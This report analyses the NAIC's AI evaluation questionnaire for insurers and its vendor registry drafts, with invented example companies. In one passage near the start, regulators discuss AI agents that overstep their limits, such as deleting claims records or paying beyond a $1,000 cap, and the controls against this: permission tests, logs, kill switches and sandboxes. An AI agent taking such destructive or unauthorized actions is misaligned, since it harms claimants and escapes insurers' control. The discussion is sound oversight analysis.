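The last of Imsirovic's four areas covers systems that can change or act without the insurer's staff. With a vendor's system, the insurer should be able to see an update, test its effect, and stop the system or return to a safe version. A contract can prove that the vendor must announce updates, while the record of an actual update would be the announcement, the insurer's test results and its decision to accept the new version.

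Imsirovic acknowledged that testing rights and update notices can be hard to get. An insurer without them could still run the same set of old claims through the system every week and look for changes in the output.

For agents, Imsirovic wanted tested permissions, logs that let the company reconstruct what happened, a kill switch that returns the process to a safe state, and a person with authority to override the agent. An insurer whose rules limit an agent to payments of $1,000, for example, could test that limit by telling the agent to pay $1,001 in a test copy of the system and keeping a record of the blocked payment. It should test the kill switch too, since stopping an agent halfway through a batch could leave some claimants paid twice and others not at all.

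In version 5.0, the NAIC covers vendors fairly well, asking how an insurer buys, tests and monitors their systems. It says little about AI agents. One item in the narrative version of Exhibit B covers how the company assesses autonomy and reversibility, but no standard question specifically mentions action logs, permission tests or a kill switch.

Regulators may also be able to see a risk that individual insurers cannot. Imsirovic warned that many insurers may rely on the same vendor, model or cloud provider, so that one weakness affects all of them at once. Insurers name vendors in Exhibits C and D, so a state that questioned 20 companies could count how many use the same one, although version 5.0 contains no instruction to do this.

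### Approving a model and approving its deployment

In Exhibit C, an insurer identifies each model by its name and version number. But a modern AI system can also include a prompt, retrieved information, memory of earlier tasks, tools and permissions. The insurer can change any of these without changing the version number.

Suppose an insurer approves a language model for summarizing claim files, and the claims department later connects it to the payment system so that it can settle windshield claims. The insurer originally reviewed whether a bad summary could mislead an adjuster, but not whether the model could pay the wrong person. Imsirovic recommended deciding in advance which changes require a new review, and a connection like this should be one of them.

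If the system carries information about a policyholder from one task to the next, the insurer also has to review that memory separately to know how long the system keeps the information and whether staff can correct or delete it on request.

Companies often expand their use of an AI tool gradually after a successful pilot and realize only later that they never redesigned the process around it. Imsirovic called this "fragile tool layering." When Houdek asked him where companies struggle most, Imsirovic named the failure to redesign operations around AI as one of the biggest problems.

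The amount of computing an insurer pays for can affect how well an AI tool performs. Imsirovic cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which AI models attempted multi-step cyberattacks. When the testers raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), performance improved by 59% without retraining. This result doesn't show how much a claims tool would change, but it is a good reason to test a tool with the same limits it will have in use.

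### What 177,000 agent tools can do

Imsirovic's other evidence from the institute was Stein (2026), *How are AI agents used?*, which examined tools for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting AI to other software. Each tool is a function that an agent can call, such as searching a database or sending an email, and developers publish tools in packages called servers.

Stein collected servers from the code-sharing site GitHub and a registry, then used a language model to check that each was genuine. This check and other filters reduced 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026. The language model also sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyze it, and "action" tools that change something outside the agent. To check the sorting, fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning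 each labeled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. Servers that can make payments increased from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. In Columbus, Imsirovic described a similar rise, from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. Most action tools were for medium-stakes work such as editing files, but finance had more tools for high-stakes occupations than expected from the overall pattern.

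The study is much weaker evidence about what insurers do. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 servers, and a download doesn't show that an agent used the server. Many downloads may come from developers who are just trying things out. About 90% of the downloads were of servers for software development and other IT work. The study also leaves out private tools, which an insurer would probably use to connect an agent to its claims system.

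General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, which should concern anyone who writes permissions for agents. An insurer can easily describe the risk of a tool that only transfers money. But an agent listed in its inventory as able to "use a browser" may be able to do almost anything an employee can do on a website, including making payments.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

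Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada, who gave the example of an agent that deletes an insurer's claims records, asked Imsirovic whether insurers prepare for failures that could bring down the whole company. Stolyarov compared such a failure to the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024, when a software update disabled systems at airlines and other businesses. Imsirovic said that companies that adopted AI early have had more time to develop their governance and tend to have higher ratings. He was more worried about newcomers that might adopt AI without thinking it through.

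In June, Stolyarov had asked whether insurers run agents in a sandbox, where an agent can make recommendations but cannot permanently change anything until a person approves. Ruiz had not yet seen a company do this smoothly between testing and live use. A sandbox would prevent the deletion unless the reviewer approved it, and a reviewer may approve the agent's hundredth request of the day without reading it. For the worst cases, a simpler protection is to deny the agent permission to delete records and to keep backups it cannot reach.

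Mary Block of Vermont suggested that insurers plan for the shutdown of an AI agent as part of disaster recovery, as they would for the sudden loss of a key employee. This would give examiners something definite to request, because companies can rehearse a recovery plan and record how long the recovery took.

### Errors between departments

Even good evidence about each system can fail to reveal problems that arise between systems. A customer's task often passes through several systems, each with a different owner. Eric Ellsworth, the consumer representative who described the "nobody home" problem, also asked the June panel whether companies test accountability across systems. Ruiz answered that inventories should name the people responsible for the connections between systems.

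Suppose a claim passes through five systems, run by different units and vendors, and each handles 98% of claims correctly. If their errors are unrelated, all five will be right on only about 90% of claims (0.98⁵), even though each system's owner could show an examiner a good test report.

The insurer could find these errors by following a sample of claims from first report to final payment. It should also record who corrected each error and how long the customer waited. The NAIC asks in Exhibit B how a company assigns responsibility for governance, but the standard questions do not include such a test.

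### How far insurers have got

Current figures on insurers' use of AI are scarce. DeMarco told the H Committee that a Boston Consulting Group report ranked insurance second to the technology industry in using AI, but near the bottom in expanding its use across the company. Microsoft sells AI to insurers, so DeMarco is not a neutral source, but the ranking fits Imsirovic's description of companies that add tools without redesigning the work.

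AI agents were still uncommon in August. Imsirovic said most were in early pilots and did lower-stakes work, such as answering frequent questions or helping with research. By November, insurers were beginning to look toward agentic AI and automation, according to Chris Newman, chief executive of the industry data-standards group ACORD (Blosfield, 2026, *Insurance AI's Next Test*).

Accounts differ on how much insurers use AI in underwriting. Insurers typically tell Imsirovic that they either do not use AI for underwriting or monitor it if they do. DeMarco saw some of the strongest interest in "straight-through processing," in which software handles an application from start to finish. The two may have been describing different markets or stages of adoption. Insurers also have a reason to sound cautious when they talk to a rating agency.

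In July, Stolyarov mentioned an NAIC survey of car insurers about AI, but it dates from 2021, before generative AI was in wide use. California's survey, which Insurance Journal reported in November, should produce newer information. The pilot states also have counts from Exhibit A and could publish combined totals if their confidentiality laws allow it.

There is even less information about governance. Imsirovic told Ommen that he had seen few written procedures. He was drawing on conversations in which most companies were keen to describe how AI would improve their processes. But a company can have a control without documenting it. At a small insurer, two experienced adjusters might check every AI summary against the file without writing the procedure down. That insurer would do badly if an examiner asked for written policies, but it could show the examiner the summaries its adjusters corrected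 last month.

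## How outside vendors of data and models would be registered and reviewed

An insurer can keep good records of how its staff test and use a model it bought and still be unable to explain how the model works. The NAIC wants the vendor framework to let regulators ask the company that built the model.

Suppose a home insurer buys a roof score, a number from 1 to 100 that a vendor calculates from aerial photographs, and charges more for houses with low scores. A homeowner complains, and the regulator asks why the roof scored 35. The insurer knows the score and how it affected the price, but it may not know which photograph the vendor used, how the software weighs missing shingles against age, or which houses the vendor trained it on, because the vendor treats these details as trade secrets. The insurer still has to defend the price to the state because it set that price.

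### Vendors without a category of their own

Most of these vendors are not insurers, agents or anything else that state insurance departments normally license. Some have registered as *advisory organizations*, a category states created for bodies that pool claims data from many insurers and publish expected costs for insurers to use in their rates. Doug Ommen of Iowa told the vendor group in August that these vendors are not really advisory organizations, according to NAIC minutes. He therefore has to refuse or revoke their registration, make them withdraw it, or find an alternative. The NAIC's 2024 project plan had already included the question of why vendors were reluctant to get this kind of license. One likely reason is that the license brings duties that make little sense for a company selling roof scores.

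Other states have made ad hoc arrangements. Lindsey Klarkowski of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) told the August meeting that Arizona had recently created a category specifically for data and model vendors. Some states let unlicensed companies submit models for information through SERFF, the NAIC's filing system. A vendor with customers in twenty states may have to deal with several of these arrangements.

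Klarkowski said NAMIC's members had not reported problems getting information from vendors, but Michael McKenney of Pennsylvania said insurers do not see their vendors' data sets and model details. Both could be right, because an insurer mostly needs to know what a score predicts and how to use it, while a regulator checking for unfair discrimination also needs to know what went into it. Klarkowski agreed that vendors and insurance departments need a way to communicate directly. Mary Block of Vermont reminded the group that it had started the project because insurers and vendors complained about the lack of a uniform system.

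### From all of insurance to pricing and underwriting

Regulators from Colorado, Florida, Iowa, Pennsylvania and Vermont wrote the first draft in late 2025, according to minutes from the NAIC (2025). That draft, the NAIC's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025), would have required a vendor to register before any insurer could use its product in a function that directly affects consumers. The NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), published on July 8, made registration voluntary and covered far less of the business.

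| | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Types of insurance | All | Property and casualty |
| Insurers' activities | Pricing, underwriting, claims, reviews of medical treatment, marketing, fraud detection | Pricing and underwriting |
| Registration | Mandatory before insurers use the product | Voluntary |
| Where vendors register | State departments or a national database | One registry, which the NAIC hosts |
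| Approval of the vendor's governance | Required for full registration | No approval step |
| Filing of data and models | Each state decides, according to risk and need | Insurer or vendor files them, as the regulator requests |

The December draft received twenty-three comment letters. The NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2026) contains the minutes of a February 26 meeting where commenters explained their letters. Kristin Abbott of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA), a trade group, called the framework unworkable and overly broad. She expected that vendors who do only a small part of their business with US insurers might be unwilling or unable to comply, and that insurers would lose access to their technology. J.P. Wieske of the American InsurTech Council (AITC), which represents insurance technology companies, was concerned about the cost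 of complying in fifty states.

Laura Panesso of Verisk, a large supplier of data and models to insurers, gave a more practical reason to narrow the scope. There are probably hundreds of vendors, and maybe thousands. States already review rates and underwriting rules, so regulators could build on that process. Claims, marketing and fraud detection raise separate problems, such as how to keep fraud investigations secret.

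Consumer representatives opposed limiting the scope to pricing and underwriting. Eric Ellsworth said that limit would suit property and casualty insurance better than health insurance, and that even poor data from a marketing vendor can lead to serious problems. He thought a short mandatory registration would not be much of a burden, since companies fill in similar forms whenever they take on a new client. Erica Eversman of the Automotive Education & Policy Institute wanted regulators to have access to claims software as well. She said that when consumers complain about a claim payment, regulators reply that they have no mandate to investigate how the insurer arrived at it.

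The group met again in San Diego on March 23, where its chair, Jason Lapham of Colorado, said commenters had misinterpreted the framework's intent, according to Carlton Fields' *Next Round of Testing*. The NAIC reported that members nevertheless agreed to start with a registry focused on governance and a consistent national framework for pricing and underwriting. After the meeting, Mondaq's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026) still predicted significant registration and review requirements, though perhaps fewer situations would trigger registration. The July draft was more favorable to the industry than Mondaq had predicted.

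Lapham told the group in July that vendors' models are common and consequential in pricing and underwriting, and that states have experience reviewing them there. That is a sensible reason to start with those two activities, but it doesn't show that the risks elsewhere are smaller. In February, Lapham had said regulators had heightened concerns about health insurers' use of outside models to review treatments. The group may add other activities in later phases, and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association has asked it to consider each one separately rather than copy the property and casualty rules.

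Lapham had hoped the group could adopt the framework at the Fall National Meeting. On November 16, he instead published a revised version, dated November 4, for another 45 days of comment, according to the NAIC. Comments are due December 30, so a vote that considers them cannot happen before 2027, and any of the July terms could still change.

### What a vendor puts in the registry

Slatewell, an invented company, sells a roof score to 14 home insurers in 22 states. One customer is Millbrook Home, a sister company of the fictional car insurer in the earlier examples. Millbrook Home adds 15% to the premium for any house that scores below 40.

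Slatewell first has to work out what kind of vendor it is. In the July draft, a pricing model is a simplified representation of what drives an insurer's losses and expenses, built for setting rates. An underwriting model helps an insurer decide whether to accept a risk and on what terms, or makes the decision automatically. Pricing and underwriting data include the output of another vendor's model. Slatewell produces its score with a model, but the score becomes pricing data when Millbrook Home uses it in its own rating formula. If Slatewell buys roof ages from another company, that company may be a data vendor too.

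The July definition of a data vendor covers companies that collect or distribute data, whatever the original source. This helps with a problem that Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada described in February. A vendor had passed on records of driving violations from several states' motor vehicle departments, and insurers used them without understanding which violations could affect a premium under Nevada law. Stolyarov argued that a company should not escape oversight just because its data came from a government.

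The definitions exclude any "licensee," a term that the NAIC defined in December but not in July. Panesso wanted the definition restored to make clear which companies are vendors. But the December definition counted advisory organizations as licensees. If it were restored, a vendor that had registered as an advisory organization, a category that fits it poorly, could fall outside the framework meant to replace that category. Yet the July draft lists "Advisory Organization" among the types of registration that the registry would show for each state.

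Slatewell decides to register and provides the following information.

| Subject | Slatewell's entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Company | Legal entity, owners, responsible officers and contact details |
| Model | Predicts the chance of a roof claim within a year; unreliable where trees hide the roof; tested against 200,000 past policies |
| Data | Clear photographs for 93% of addresses, on average 14 months old; a log of the source and date of each one |
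| Internal oversight | Who approves a new version, who checks the data, and what staff do when a photograph is missing |
| Consumers | How a homeowner can see the score and send proof of a new roof |
| Customers | The 14 insurers that bought the score |

The governance behind these entries must be consistent with the NAIC's 2020 Principles and the Model Bulletin. Slatewell also commits to answering regulators' questions within "specified timeframes," though the July draft does not set any. A regulator could ask for change logs, audit trails and test results, including the results of any bias tests.

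The entry on consumers could be the most useful one for a homeowner whose score was based on a photograph of a neighbor's roof. But the NAIC says only that vendors "should" explain how consumers can correct records, and it lets vendors set the limits on corrections. Some vendors may also have duties under state data broker laws, such as California's Delete Act. Lapham had no ready answer in July when James Mao of the accounting firm Grant Thornton asked how those laws would fit with the framework.

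Under the December draft, Slatewell would have become "registered" only after a state accepted its governance program. Without that step, it is unclear whether anyone would read the documents before a problem arose. Scott Kosnoff of the law firm Faegre Drinker asked whether the NAIC would judge the documents' quality or only check that they were there. Lapham replied that the group still had to balance the states' responsibilities against their comfort with handing reviews to NAIC staff. He agreed with Anthony Habayeb of Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, that the registry looked more like a structured store of information than a review process.

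Ellsworth asked what would happen if a vendor with a lot of personal data had no governance documents. Lapham assumed that such a vendor could not register but acknowledged that the framework did not address the point.

An insurer could easily mistake registration for approval. One of the February letters collected by the NAIC (2026) supported optional registration partly because it would identify vendors that had "met certain best practices." The July registry could not identify those vendors unless someone checked their practices. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the NAIC did not design the registry as a licensing system. Slatewell's sales staff might still put "NAIC registered" on its brochure. A clear statement in the registry that no regulator has approved the product would be an easy precaution.

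### Who could see a vendor's trade secrets

Regulators would use the registry to see which vendors supply insurers in their state and which insurers bought each product. They could also count how many insurers depend on one vendor.

Scott Harrison of the AITC objected in August that the registry would be public and would reveal insurers' business relationships. McKenney and Stolyarov replied that this would not be a problem because states already disclose which vendors insurers use in rating and underwriting. Only the proprietary parts of the models are confidential. However, in the July draft the NAIC gives regulators access and promises to keep vendors' submissions confidential, so the registry might not be public at all.

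State open-records laws apply to state insurance departments but not to the NAIC. Once the NAIC shares a document with a department, that state's law determines whether a journalist or a competitor can obtain it. The NAIC therefore commits to share information that a vendor marks as confidential only with states that have the authority to keep it confidential.

Suppose Slatewell marks the document describing its scoring method as confidential. One state protects vendors' trade secrets, so its regulator can read the document. A neighboring state protects only what insurers file, so the NAIC withholds the document from that state's regulator, who may learn that Millbrook Home uses the score but not how Slatewell calculates it. The NAIC sets no test for what a vendor may mark as confidential, so a cautious vendor could mark nearly everything.

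The neighboring regulator could still request the method directly as part of a filing, and the NAIC's control over sharing would not apply to that request. Slatewell would have to hand over the method without protection or risk losing its customers in that state. Bryan Rehor of ZestyAI, which supplies property analytics to insurers, argued that vendors should not have to file in a state until it protects them as well as it protects insurers. The NAIC only encourages states to provide equal protection, and acknowledges that some may need new statutes to do so.

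Rehor's condition seems fair to vendors, because a company cannot make a published method secret again. But it would leave homeowners in some states with weaker oversight until their legislatures acted. A regulator could reduce the problem by inspecting the most sensitive material without taking a copy, if state law allows that.

A central registry is also an attractive target for hackers, because one break-in could expose documents from many vendors. The July draft reduces this risk somewhat by having vendors supply the most detailed technical material only when a regulator asks for it. The NAIC could reduce it further by leaving that material with the vendor and recording only where to find it.

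### Filing the data and models

Insurers would continue to file their rates and underwriting rules under each state's existing law. When an insurer uses a vendor's data or model, the July draft also requires a filing for that product, which the regulator can have the insurer include in its own filing or have the vendor submit separately. Either way, the vendor must provide the same kind of information that an insurer provides when it files its own model.

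The July text is stricter than the first draft about filing but less strict about registration. In February, Sandra Darby of Maine complained that the first draft did not make clear that states would still require vendors' models to be filed and approved before use. The July text addresses her concern but is not entirely consistent. It requires someone to file a vendor's product, yet it also leaves every state's filing requirements for data and models unchanged. An insurer in a state that does not currently require such filings could reasonably wonder which sentence applies.

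Filing the roof model directly with regulators would be convenient for Slatewell. If all 14 of its customers sold home insurance in all 22 states and each filed the model, regulators would receive the same material 308 times. If Slatewell filed once in each state, they would receive it 22 times, and Slatewell would not have to show its method to any insurer. For this reason, Rehor called direct filing the right design.

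Some states have the power to evaluate an insurer's rates but not to approve a vendor's product separately. In those states, the regulator would treat Slatewell's filing as part of Millbrook Home's, and Millbrook Home would have to show that the score produces actuarially sound rates.

It can do some of that without seeing inside the model. Suppose houses that scored below 40 cost Millbrook Home an average of $1,380 a year in claims, while otherwise similar houses with higher scores cost $1,200. The 15% difference supports the surcharge. But only Slatewell has the information that would show why a particular roof scored 35, or whether the model uses something about the neighborhood as a substitute for the roof's condition.

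States also draw the line between pricing and underwriting in different places. The July draft treats placing a customer in a tier, or price group, as underwriting. David Dahl of Oregon said tiering is usually pricing, and Stolyarov said Nevada counts it as pricing even when the tier determines which of a group's companies insures the customer. The framework covers both, but a state may have different filing rules for each.

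### Can a vendor refuse?

In July, Eversman asked why registration should be voluntary if it benefits insurers and regulators. Lapham expected the incentive to come from insurers, which may prefer registered vendors. In August, McKenney explained that a mandatory system would need legislation, and the results might differ from state to state, while regulators can set up a voluntary registry themselves.

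APCIA considered the July draft a meaningful improvement, but Abbott questioned whether registration would be voluntary in practice. If a vendor fails to provide requested information about its data or model, a regulator may prohibit every insurer in the state from using the product for pricing or underwriting. The July draft does not limit this to registered vendors. Slatewell could stay out of the registry, but if it ignored a regulator's questions it could lose all its customers in that state. (Whether a particular state has the power to do this depends on its own law.)

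Abbott argued that insurers should not lose useful tools because a vendor chooses not to register or to disclose proprietary information. Her point about registration is reasonable, and the July draft does not make failure to register a ground for a ban. Her point about disclosure is weaker, because a regulator needs to know how an insurer arrived at a price to check whether it is lawful. An insurer should not be able to avoid that check by buying a model instead of building one.

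Rehor accepted that vendors should file documents with regulators but wanted the ban limited by a materiality threshold, written notice, and time to correct the problem. These limits would be a small burden on regulators. Without them, a state could ban the score over one late answer from Slatewell, and Millbrook Home would have to remove the surcharge from its rates and refile.

### Does the framework duplicate existing work?

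Harrison and Klarkowski both argued that the NAIC was building something new before examining what already works. Harrison said an existing review process for property and casualty rates and underwriting appeared to be working and that other states could use it. Klarkowski wanted the group to identify gaps in current rules first, and to coordinate with other NAIC groups that deal with vendors, particularly one on modernizing market conduct regulation. According to NAMIC, the market conduct group's workplan includes oversight of third parties, with recommendations due for consideration at the same Fall National Meeting.

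Wanchin Chou of Connecticut asked NAMIC for a specific list of the duplications. The request is fair, because the amount of duplication depends on how states use the registry. If a state accepts Slatewell's registry documents in place of the same documents in fourteen insurers' filings, everyone has less work. If the state requires both, Slatewell has to keep two sets of documents consistent. Habayeb had warned in July that information in the registry could conflict with what a state requested separately.

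States could also save work by reading each other's questions. Raymond Guzman of Maryland passed on a question from the state's chief actuary about whether one state could see another's responses to a vendor's filing. Lapham was not sure the framework allowed this but agreed the group should consider it. Suppose regulators in one state found that Slatewell's model gives low scores to any roof with solar panels. Without a way to share that finding, regulators in each of the other 21 states would have to discover the problem themselves.

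### Signing for uses the vendor does not control

Every year, a registered vendor would update its documents, and a senior leader would sign an attestation. The signer would need relevant technical expertise and the authority to approve the governance of data and models. The December draft required only a "senior officer." Chou had pointed out in February that a chief executive may lack the credentials to sign, while a chief actuary or chief data scientist would have them.

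The signer must attest that the vendor's governance program is in place and effective, which Slatewell's chief data scientist should be able to judge. The signer must also attest that the data and models comply with insurance law in every state where insurers use them for pricing and underwriting.

Panesso and Rehor both objected to the second statement. A vendor does not control which rating plan an insurer puts a score into or how the insurer uses it, and may not know. Suppose a state requires insurers to give homeowners 60 days to repair a roof before refusing to renew their policies. Slatewell sells its score to help set prices, but Millbrook Home also uses it to refuse renewals immediately. Millbrook Home would then break the law using a score that Slatewell's chief data scientist had certified as lawful in that state.

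Chou replied that vendors have many more staff than regulators do, so regulators want vendors to take responsibility for what they build and sign for it. This is a good argument for requiring some attestation, but it doesn't support this one, because having more staff would not tell Slatewell what Millbrook Home does with the score. Rehor said a vendor could attest that the product it licensed was compliant, and Chou agreed that insurers have their own responsibility. Panesso suggested softer wording, under which a vendor would attest that it had reviewed its products "in conjunction with" the applicable laws.

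Panesso's wording may be too weak, since a vendor could review the law, find a problem and still sign truthfully. Rehor's version is better but needs more detail. Slatewell could attest that its score uses no data that a state prohibits, that its documents are accurate, and that the score is lawful for the uses it lists. Millbrook Home would attest that it stays within those uses or has checked any other uses itself. If Millbrook used a pricing score to cancel policies, the regulator would know which company to question.

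The July draft includes no penalty for a false attestation. Chou also suggested that vendors submit a yearly plan of how many AI models they expect to introduce, so that regulators could arrange enough staff to review them.

### When the roof score changes

A vendor could change its model after signing, so the framework also requires it to notify the registry of material changes to a model or data set, including a decision to retire a model. Regulators can ask for documents if a change appears to significantly alter the model's behavior, risk or effect on consumers. Lapham said vendors should give notice "in a timely manner," but the July draft sets no deadline and does not define "material."

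Suppose Slatewell releases a new version that recognizes damaged shingles more accurately. The average score among Millbrook Home's 50,000 customers falls only from 62 to 61, but 4,000 houses drop below 40 and 3,600 rise to 40 or above. The surcharge on a base premium of $1,800 is $270 a year, so Millbrook Home collects $1,080,000 in new surcharges and gives up $972,000 in old ones.

Millbrook Home's income rises by $108,000, a small amount for a large insurer. Yet 7,600 households pay $270 more or less than before, although their roofs have not changed. A test based on the average score or the insurer's finances would classify this update as immaterial.

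Slatewell could not count the affected households alone, because it may not know that Millbrook Home uses 40 as its cutoff. But it could score the same sample of houses with both versions and report how many scores changed by more than ten points. The NAIC could set a percentage above which every vendor must give notice.

Slatewell may add new photographs every week, and a notice for each batch would make the important notices harder to find. A change in the source of the photographs, or in how the software handles a missing one, is more likely to matter. APCIA also wanted the NAIC to explain how it would treat older models that insurers already use and how long companies would have to adapt.

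The notice goes to the registry, which the July draft opens to regulators but not to insurers. Unless Millbrook Home's contract requires Slatewell to announce updates, the insurer might not learn of the new version until customers complain about their renewal prices.

### What remains the insurer's job

The NAIC still holds insurers "fully responsible" for complying with insurance law when they use a vendor's data or model, and Lapham said in July that a vendor's registration does not replace the insurer's own due diligence.

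Millbrook Home would have to check that the roof score suits its own customers. If Slatewell tested the score mainly on tile roofs in Florida, it may work badly on shingle roofs in Minnesota. Millbrook Home must also validate, test and monitor the score, and make sure the data are complete and accurate enough for their purpose. That would include finding out how old the photographs are. Millbrook Home remains responsible for complying with the laws on pricing, underwriting, unfair trade practices and unfair discrimination.

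The insurer must also secure access to the necessary information for itself and for regulators. The July draft refers to "contacts" that permit this, presumably a misprint for "contracts," since Lapham said the duty concerns contract terms. This duty is stricter than the Model Bulletin, under which insurers should seek such terms only where appropriate and available. Abbott asked the NAIC to recognize the practical limits on insurers' oversight and to support insurers that try in good faith to comply.

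McKenney sees it as an advantage that vendors could give regulators information while keeping it from insurers. Richie Frederick of Florida said insurers need some transparency too, at least enough to understand the tools they use and have confidence in them. Under the July draft, a regulator could know more about a model than the insurer that is legally responsible for it. If a regulator found a serious flaw in Slatewell's score while reviewing Millbrook Home's rates, the draft has no procedure for warning the other 13 insurers.

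## What legal force the questions have in a state

Vendors can stay out of the proposed registry, but an insurer may have to complete the Supplement once a state uses a legal power to require it. The form is not binding on its own. In late 2025, David Snyder of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association asked whether the pilot would be mandatory. According to NAIC minutes, Michael Humphreys of Pennsylvania answered that the NAIC had no authority to bind states to a mandatory pilot and that the decision belonged to the participating states.

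### How an optional form becomes a duty to answer

The questions gain legal force through the letter that comes with the form. In version 5.0, the NAIC tells regulators to cite "examination or other authority as appropriate" when they request information. Connecticut, one of the pilot states, has already told insurers which authority it would use. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024), the state's version of the Model Bulletin, cites sections 38a-15 and 38a-16 of the state's statutes as the basis for market conduct examinations and investigations. The department can use them to monitor insurers periodically or to follow up on consumers' complaints.

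If Millbrook Auto, the fictional car insurer, has its legal home in Connecticut and the department sends it Exhibit A with a letter citing those two sections, Millbrook has to treat the exhibit as it would an examiner's request for claim files. Under the NAIC's model law on examinations, which states have adopted with their own changes, refusing an examiner's reasonable written request is grounds for suspending or not renewing a company's license. Few insurers would risk that over a questionnaire. They are more likely to argue that the request is unreasonable, for example because it covers too many business areas or gives them too little time to reply.

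Millbrook has to answer truthfully, but its answers don't have to be good ones, because the Supplement creates no new requirements for its AIS Program. A false answer is much riskier than an embarrassing one, since states can generally punish an insurer for a false statement to a regulator even if it mistreated nobody.

It is less clear whether insurers must respond when a state sends the exhibits as a separate survey. State laws often let a commissioner make inquiries outside an examination, but the wording and the penalties for not replying vary. *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, reports from the working group's February 2026 discussion that taking part could be mandatory, depending on the state and circumstances.

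Foley & Lardner also knew of regulators who had assured companies that they would not use the pilot as a compliance tool. That would encourage frank answers, but Version 5.0 contains no such promise. A regulator who learns from Exhibit C that a model underpays claims is unlikely to ignore it, so an insurer would be wise to get the assurance in writing.

The pilot states concentrated on domestic insurers, those legally based in the state. They expected to contact one to ten companies each, though a few planned to contact more, according to the law firm Bressler. An insurer's home state usually leads the examination of its finances, but any state where it sells policies can examine how it treats customers there. After the pilot, Millbrook could therefore receive the exhibits from a state where it has only a few thousand policyholders.

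### Who can see the answers

An insurer that fills out all four exhibits gives regulators a fairly full account of how it uses AI. Competitors would want to see the model inventory and the list of data sources, while a lawyer suing the company would be more interested in the fields on known limitations and the date of the last test.

Insurers raised the confidentiality of their answers early. In November 2025 the regulators replied, in an NAIC summary, that the answers would have the same protection as those in any market or financial inquiry, under each state's examination authority. Version 5.0 contains a similar promise to keep the information confidential, "consistent with the requesting state's relevant authority." That condition limits the promise, because only a state's own statutes can exempt a document from its open-records law.

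Confidentiality protections are usually strong in an examination. Under the NAIC's model examination law, examiners' working papers and the documents they obtain from a company are confidential and cannot be subpoenaed. But the commissioner can publish the final report once the company has had a chance to respond. The public could therefore learn that examiners found a fault in Millbrook's repair-cost model without seeing the model inventory that led them to it.

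A stand-alone survey may not have the same protection. Some states' confidentiality laws also cover market analysis and other inquiries short of an examination. In states where they don't, the insurer may have to rely on a general trade-secret exemption and justify it for each document. That exemption might cover the formula in Millbrook's repair-cost model, but probably not the fact that Millbrook cut the team approving its estimates from 30 people to 10, which would embarrass the company if published but has no commercial value to a rival.

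Bressler reports that the working group expected the answers to stay confidential under state examination and analysis laws, however a state approached a company. Foley & Lardner advises insurers not to assume that this protection is automatic. It recommends that a company identify the law that applies, use any confidentiality form the state requires, mark every document and control how it sends them. This more cautious advice is better, because the working group's expectation would not help an insurer much if a journalist requested the survey answers and the state's statute mentioned only examinations.

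Reusing an answer can also change how well it is protected from disclosure. The NAIC told companies before the pilot that the confidentiality rules of the state running the examination would apply. If Millbrook completes Exhibit B for an examination in one state and then sends a copy to another state that is only conducting a survey, the second state's law governs that copy and might protect it less.

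Confidentiality also disadvantages policyholders. Someone who suspects that an insurer's software undervalued a damaged car cannot read what the insurer told the regulator about that software, and has to rely on the examiner to find any problem.

### One finding, from questionnaire to penalty

The examiner had planned to compare Millbrook's repair estimates with the final repair bills, ZIP code by ZIP code. Suppose the sample shows that Millbrook's payments fell short of the bills by an average of $200 in 15 ZIP codes, compared with $20 elsewhere. Most residents of those 15 ZIP codes are Black, and Millbrook settles 9,000 claims a year there.

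The examiner first has to find the cause. The Connecticut bulletin warns insurers that the department may ask for records of testing and audits and for their contracts with AI vendors, including terms on the source of the data and cooperation with regulators. It also allows the department to bring in outside specialists. In this case, the specialists find that the vendor's labor rates for the 15 ZIP codes are three years out of date.

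The examiner then has to connect the finding to a law. State claims laws based on the NAIC's model generally prohibit practices such as failing to settle fairly when the insurer clearly owes the money. A single low payment is seldom a violation, because the insurer usually has to have acted flagrantly, or so often that the conduct amounts to a general business practice. A model that repeats the same error 9,000 times probably meets that standard.

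Racial discrimination would be harder to prove. Nobody at Millbrook or the vendor chose the old labor rates because of race, and the model had no data on race. Whether an unintended effect is illegal depends on the wording of the state's statute. The examiner can still pursue the case under the claims law, which applies regardless of the policyholders' race.

Before the department makes the report final, Millbrook can respond to it. Under the NAIC's model examination law, it would have up to 30 days. Many cases would end with an agreement at this point. Millbrook might update the labor rates, recalculate a year of claims and pay the difference. If it paid the extra $180 on each of the 9,000 claims, the total would be:

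9,000 × $180 = $1,620,000

The department could also require regular reports or appoint an outside monitor. If Millbrook refused to settle, the commissioner could hold a hearing and then order the company to stop the practice, fine it, or in a serious case suspend its license.

The fine might be the smallest part of what Millbrook would have to pay. The NAIC's model laws on unfair trade and claims practices allow fines of up to $1,000 per violation and $100,000 in total. If the company acted flagrantly and in conscious disregard of the law, the limits are $25,000 per violation and $250,000 in total. States set their own amounts, and some are much higher. Under the model figures, Millbrook would reach the lower cap after its first hundred claims, and even the higher cap is less than a sixth of what it would repay.

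Millbrook's answers to the Supplement could affect which cap applies. Suppose it wrote in Exhibit C that it compares estimates with final bills every quarter, and the quarterly reports had shown the gap in those ZIP codes for a year. The department could argue that Millbrook knew about the underpayments and continued them. An insurer that had never made the comparison could more easily argue that it didn't know. This gives insurers a reason not to test, which is one argument for states to require testing.

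Regulators have taken a case over claims software through most of these stages, although it predates the current kinds of AI. In October 2010, Allstate agreed to pay $10 million to 45 states and change its practices after a joint market conduct examination of its use of Colossus, a program that helps adjusters value injury claims. The examiners objected to how inconsistently Allstate had tuned and supervised the program, but did not find that it had systematically underpaid people. The parties settled, so no court ruled on the case, but it shows that regulators could act against poor oversight of claims software under ordinary insurance law long before AI questionnaires existed.

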